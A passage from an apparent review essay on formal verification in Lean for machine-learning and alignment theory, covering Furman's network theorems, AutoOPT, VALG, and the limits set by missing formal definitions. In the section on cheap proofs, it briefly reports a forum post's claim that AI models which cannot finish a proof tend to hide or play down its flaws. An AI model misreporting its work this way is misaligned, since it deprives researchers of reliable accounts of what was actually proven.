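The researchers chose these two theorems to formalize, and AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI wrote the Lean code. Comparator confirmed that the proofs establish the target statements. The researchers then read both statements, with their definitions and hypotheses, and affirmed that they match the paper. They did not audit the proof scripts line by line or match intermediate steps to the written proof. This division of work was reasonable because the proof kernel had already checked the scripts.

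The paper defines the network's output by passing values through the tree, while the Lean code defines it as one large sum of products. An appendix gives a written argument that the two definitions agree, but the Lean project doesn't include that argument.

Formalization revealed no major flaw, but it exposed a problem in the written proof when the target is zero everywhere. One step shrinks each connection in the network to the smallest size the target needs. A zero target needs connections of size zero, which the paper's definition of a network forbids. The theorem was still true, and the researchers added a separate argument for this case.

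Furman and colleagues propose that theory papers should increasingly include Lean proofs as supplementary material when their results are self-contained, concern simplified models, and use mathematics that existing libraries already cover. Later papers could reuse the definitions, and researchers could compare the assumptions of different theorems directly. Furman and colleagues acknowledge that only experiments can show whether a simplified model captures what happens in real networks.

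Their experience supports the proposal for papers like theirs, but it's weak evidence about the benefits, because the only error they found was in a trivial case. They also didn't record how much effort the checking took. The proposal also needs some agreement on what papers should disclose. The index in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* is a good model because it links each result to its Lean code and discloses the bound that the paper assumes. Without such an index, readers may think that more of a paper was machine-checked than actually was.

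### Building checks into the research

Kim and colleagues use Lean during the research itself. Their system, AutoOPT, produced the new gradient method described earlier. AutoOPT's numerical stage covered runs of 1 to 25 steps and proved the step sizes optimal for runs of up to 5, so the language model had to find formulas that hold for any number of steps. The researchers approve the mathematical setup before an agent writes any code, confirm that the formal statements match the paper's, and interpret the results.

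A second method had existed only as tables of numbers for up to five steps. It applies to functions whose curvature lies between μ and L, and each step multiplies the upper bound on the distance from the optimal value by (1 − √(μ/L))². When μ/L = 0.01, that factor is 0.81. The Lean projects for the two methods have 7,384 and 7,985 lines.

The paper also leaves some proofs for readers to generate. It states without a detailed proof that both methods have a certain symmetry, and says that readers who want a proof and a Lean verification can run AutoOPT to get them. This works because the problem has a standard form. AutoOPT doesn't yet handle stochastic methods, which include almost all neural network training.

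Researchers working on less settled problems in learning theory often change the assumptions while they look for a proof. *VALG* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for this kind of work that uses AI reviewers instead of a proof assistant. Before each attempt, the system writes down the exact assumptions and the goal, then keeps them fixed. If the attempt fails, a reviewer decides whether the fault lies in one derivation, in the structure of the proof or in the theorem itself. The system may change the theorem only in the last case, and it must record how the new version differs from the original question.

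VALG attempted nine subproblems from five open-problem papers at COLT 2026, a learning theory conference. It produced 22 candidate theorems and fully answered two of the subproblems. The other seven runs gave special cases, conditional results or results about restricted methods. One question was whether a training method can split a three-dimensional table of numbers into r simple pieces using a number of components that grows more slowly than r². VALG's theorem shows this only for pieces that barely overlap and whose weights differ by at most 0.125% before random noise is added.

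VALG's evaluation penalizes this kind of weakening. For example, a theorem that assumes the main unresolved property can score at most 3 out of 10. The developers audited the proofs only roughly and say more experts may need to verify them, so the two full solutions still need a more thorough check. A proof assistant could provide one, since each finished theorem has fixed assumptions and a fixed goal.

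### The case for cheap proofs

*Theoretical Alignment's Second Chance*, a forum post from December 2024, predicted that AI would soon make proofs so easy to produce that alignment theorists would mainly need good questions. According to the post, models would be able to write near-superhuman Lean proofs "in the coming months", and theorists had two to three months to prepare. The post argued that they should agree on formal definitions and each write a list of 100 to 1,000 questions. It also recommended requiring formal verification, because when models can't complete a proof, what they write tends to hide or play down the flaws.

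The forecast was right about the direction of progress, but its timeline was much too short. Eleven months later, Zhang still thought a language model couldn't formalize the convergence of Q-learning with little human help. Claude formalized Fermat's Last Theorem about 20 months after the post. By October 2026, AI systems had also formalized proofs for 40 of the 50 *Annals* theorems. One commenter on the post had said the wait could easily last several years, which now looks like an overestimate.

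The post's advice to demand formal proofs has held up well. AI models now produce far more written mathematics than experts can read, and OpenAI's eleven preprints show that even a leading lab's internal review isn't enough. A theorist could publish a formally stated conjecture, offer a reward for a proof, and accept one from a stranger or a machine without judging the prover's competence. Something like this happened with natural latents, where contributors working largely with AI models quickly improved on Lorell's theorem.

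*Asking the Right Question* (Miranda, 2026) describes this division of labour between computers and people as a form of scalable oversight, meaning supervision that still works when AI systems produce more than people can examine.

But the post also predicted that theoretical alignment would speed up more than any other kind of alignment research, and there is little sign of that. The only prominent alignment conjecture settled using AI and Lean is the one about natural latents.

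### The shortage of definitions

A likely reason soon emerged when someone asked to see the list of questions and the post's author replied that "the language to ask the questions doesn't exist yet". The Lean community had not formalized most of the necessary concepts, including Nash equilibria and computational complexity. The author, an undergraduate, started a project to formalize them, but it quickly grew too large for one person.

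Some of these gaps have closed. For example, Lean now has a library with Nash equilibria. Other concepts, such as the "safe" AI system that troubled the Manifund applicant, have no agreed definition even on paper, so a faster prover doesn't help with questions about them.

Formal statements are hard to get right even when the concepts are clear. In the *Annals* project, people wrote and reviewed all 50 formal statements by hand, and AI audits still found mistakes in 11. FormalConjectures, a collection of 3,604 formal statements, has needed 511 corrections. When Zhang and colleagues built their learning theory library, three false statements passed several rounds of review by the AI agent that was trying to prove them. The agent kept reworking its proofs, and only a person who constructed counterexamples realized that the statements were wrong.

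AI can help here too, because AI audits found the errors in the *Annals* statements, and nobody has found another since the release. But an audit compares a formal statement with a written theorem, so auditing a definition of deception would first require a precise description of what people mean by the word. Miranda is optimistic that this is possible, and thinks mathematics could in principle express even love. No evidence from alignment research supports that much confidence. *From Axioms to Algorithms* defines an aligned AI in a way that only an AI indifferent between all outcomes could satisfy.

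The people who stress definitions therefore better explain what is holding alignment theory back now. Their view is compatible with much of the forum post, whose first recommendation was to write definitions before the provers arrived.

### Certainty without understanding

Researchers can also learn very little from a proof that is certain, as with Lorell's natural latents proof. Theorists want to know why a theorem holds because the reason may show them how to design a better method or which assumptions they could drop. Miranda's colleagues have noticed students who are sure they have found something with AI but can't explain why or spot the errors in it. Miranda replies that researchers can concentrate on understanding the statement, the definitions and the assumptions. That is enough for someone who only wants to use a theorem, but not for someone who wants to extend it.

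Kim and colleagues take this objection seriously even though their own system produces proofs automatically. They argue that correct new results are no longer scarce, so authors should publish only the interesting ones. They see little value in an optimization method with an opaque proof unless the authors can draw some general insight from it. They also want authors to label each claim as human-verified, formally verified, checked by a language model, supported by numerical evidence, or conjectured.

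Formalization sometimes increases understanding. It led Li and colleagues to a more general bound for gradient descent, and Furman and colleagues found that one of their theorems needs only a special case of a lemma they had proved in general. These gains are modest, and they came from people who studied the formal proofs. As AI systems write more of the Lean code, fewer people will have a reason to study the proofs.

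Checking may also influence which problems people choose. Furman and colleagues formalized the two theorems whose proofs rely mostly on linear algebra, which Mathlib covers well. They left out a related result, that from any imperfect setting of the weights some path leads to a lower loss without the loss ever rising, because its proof uses algebraic geometry that they considered out of scope. That result applies to every setting of the weights, while their checked theorem about local minima requires the smallest possible weights. If reviewers or funders began to expect Lean proofs, researchers would have reason to prefer questions that the libraries already cover. In alignment, those questions include finite games and bounds on average error, but not whether a trained model has a hidden objective.
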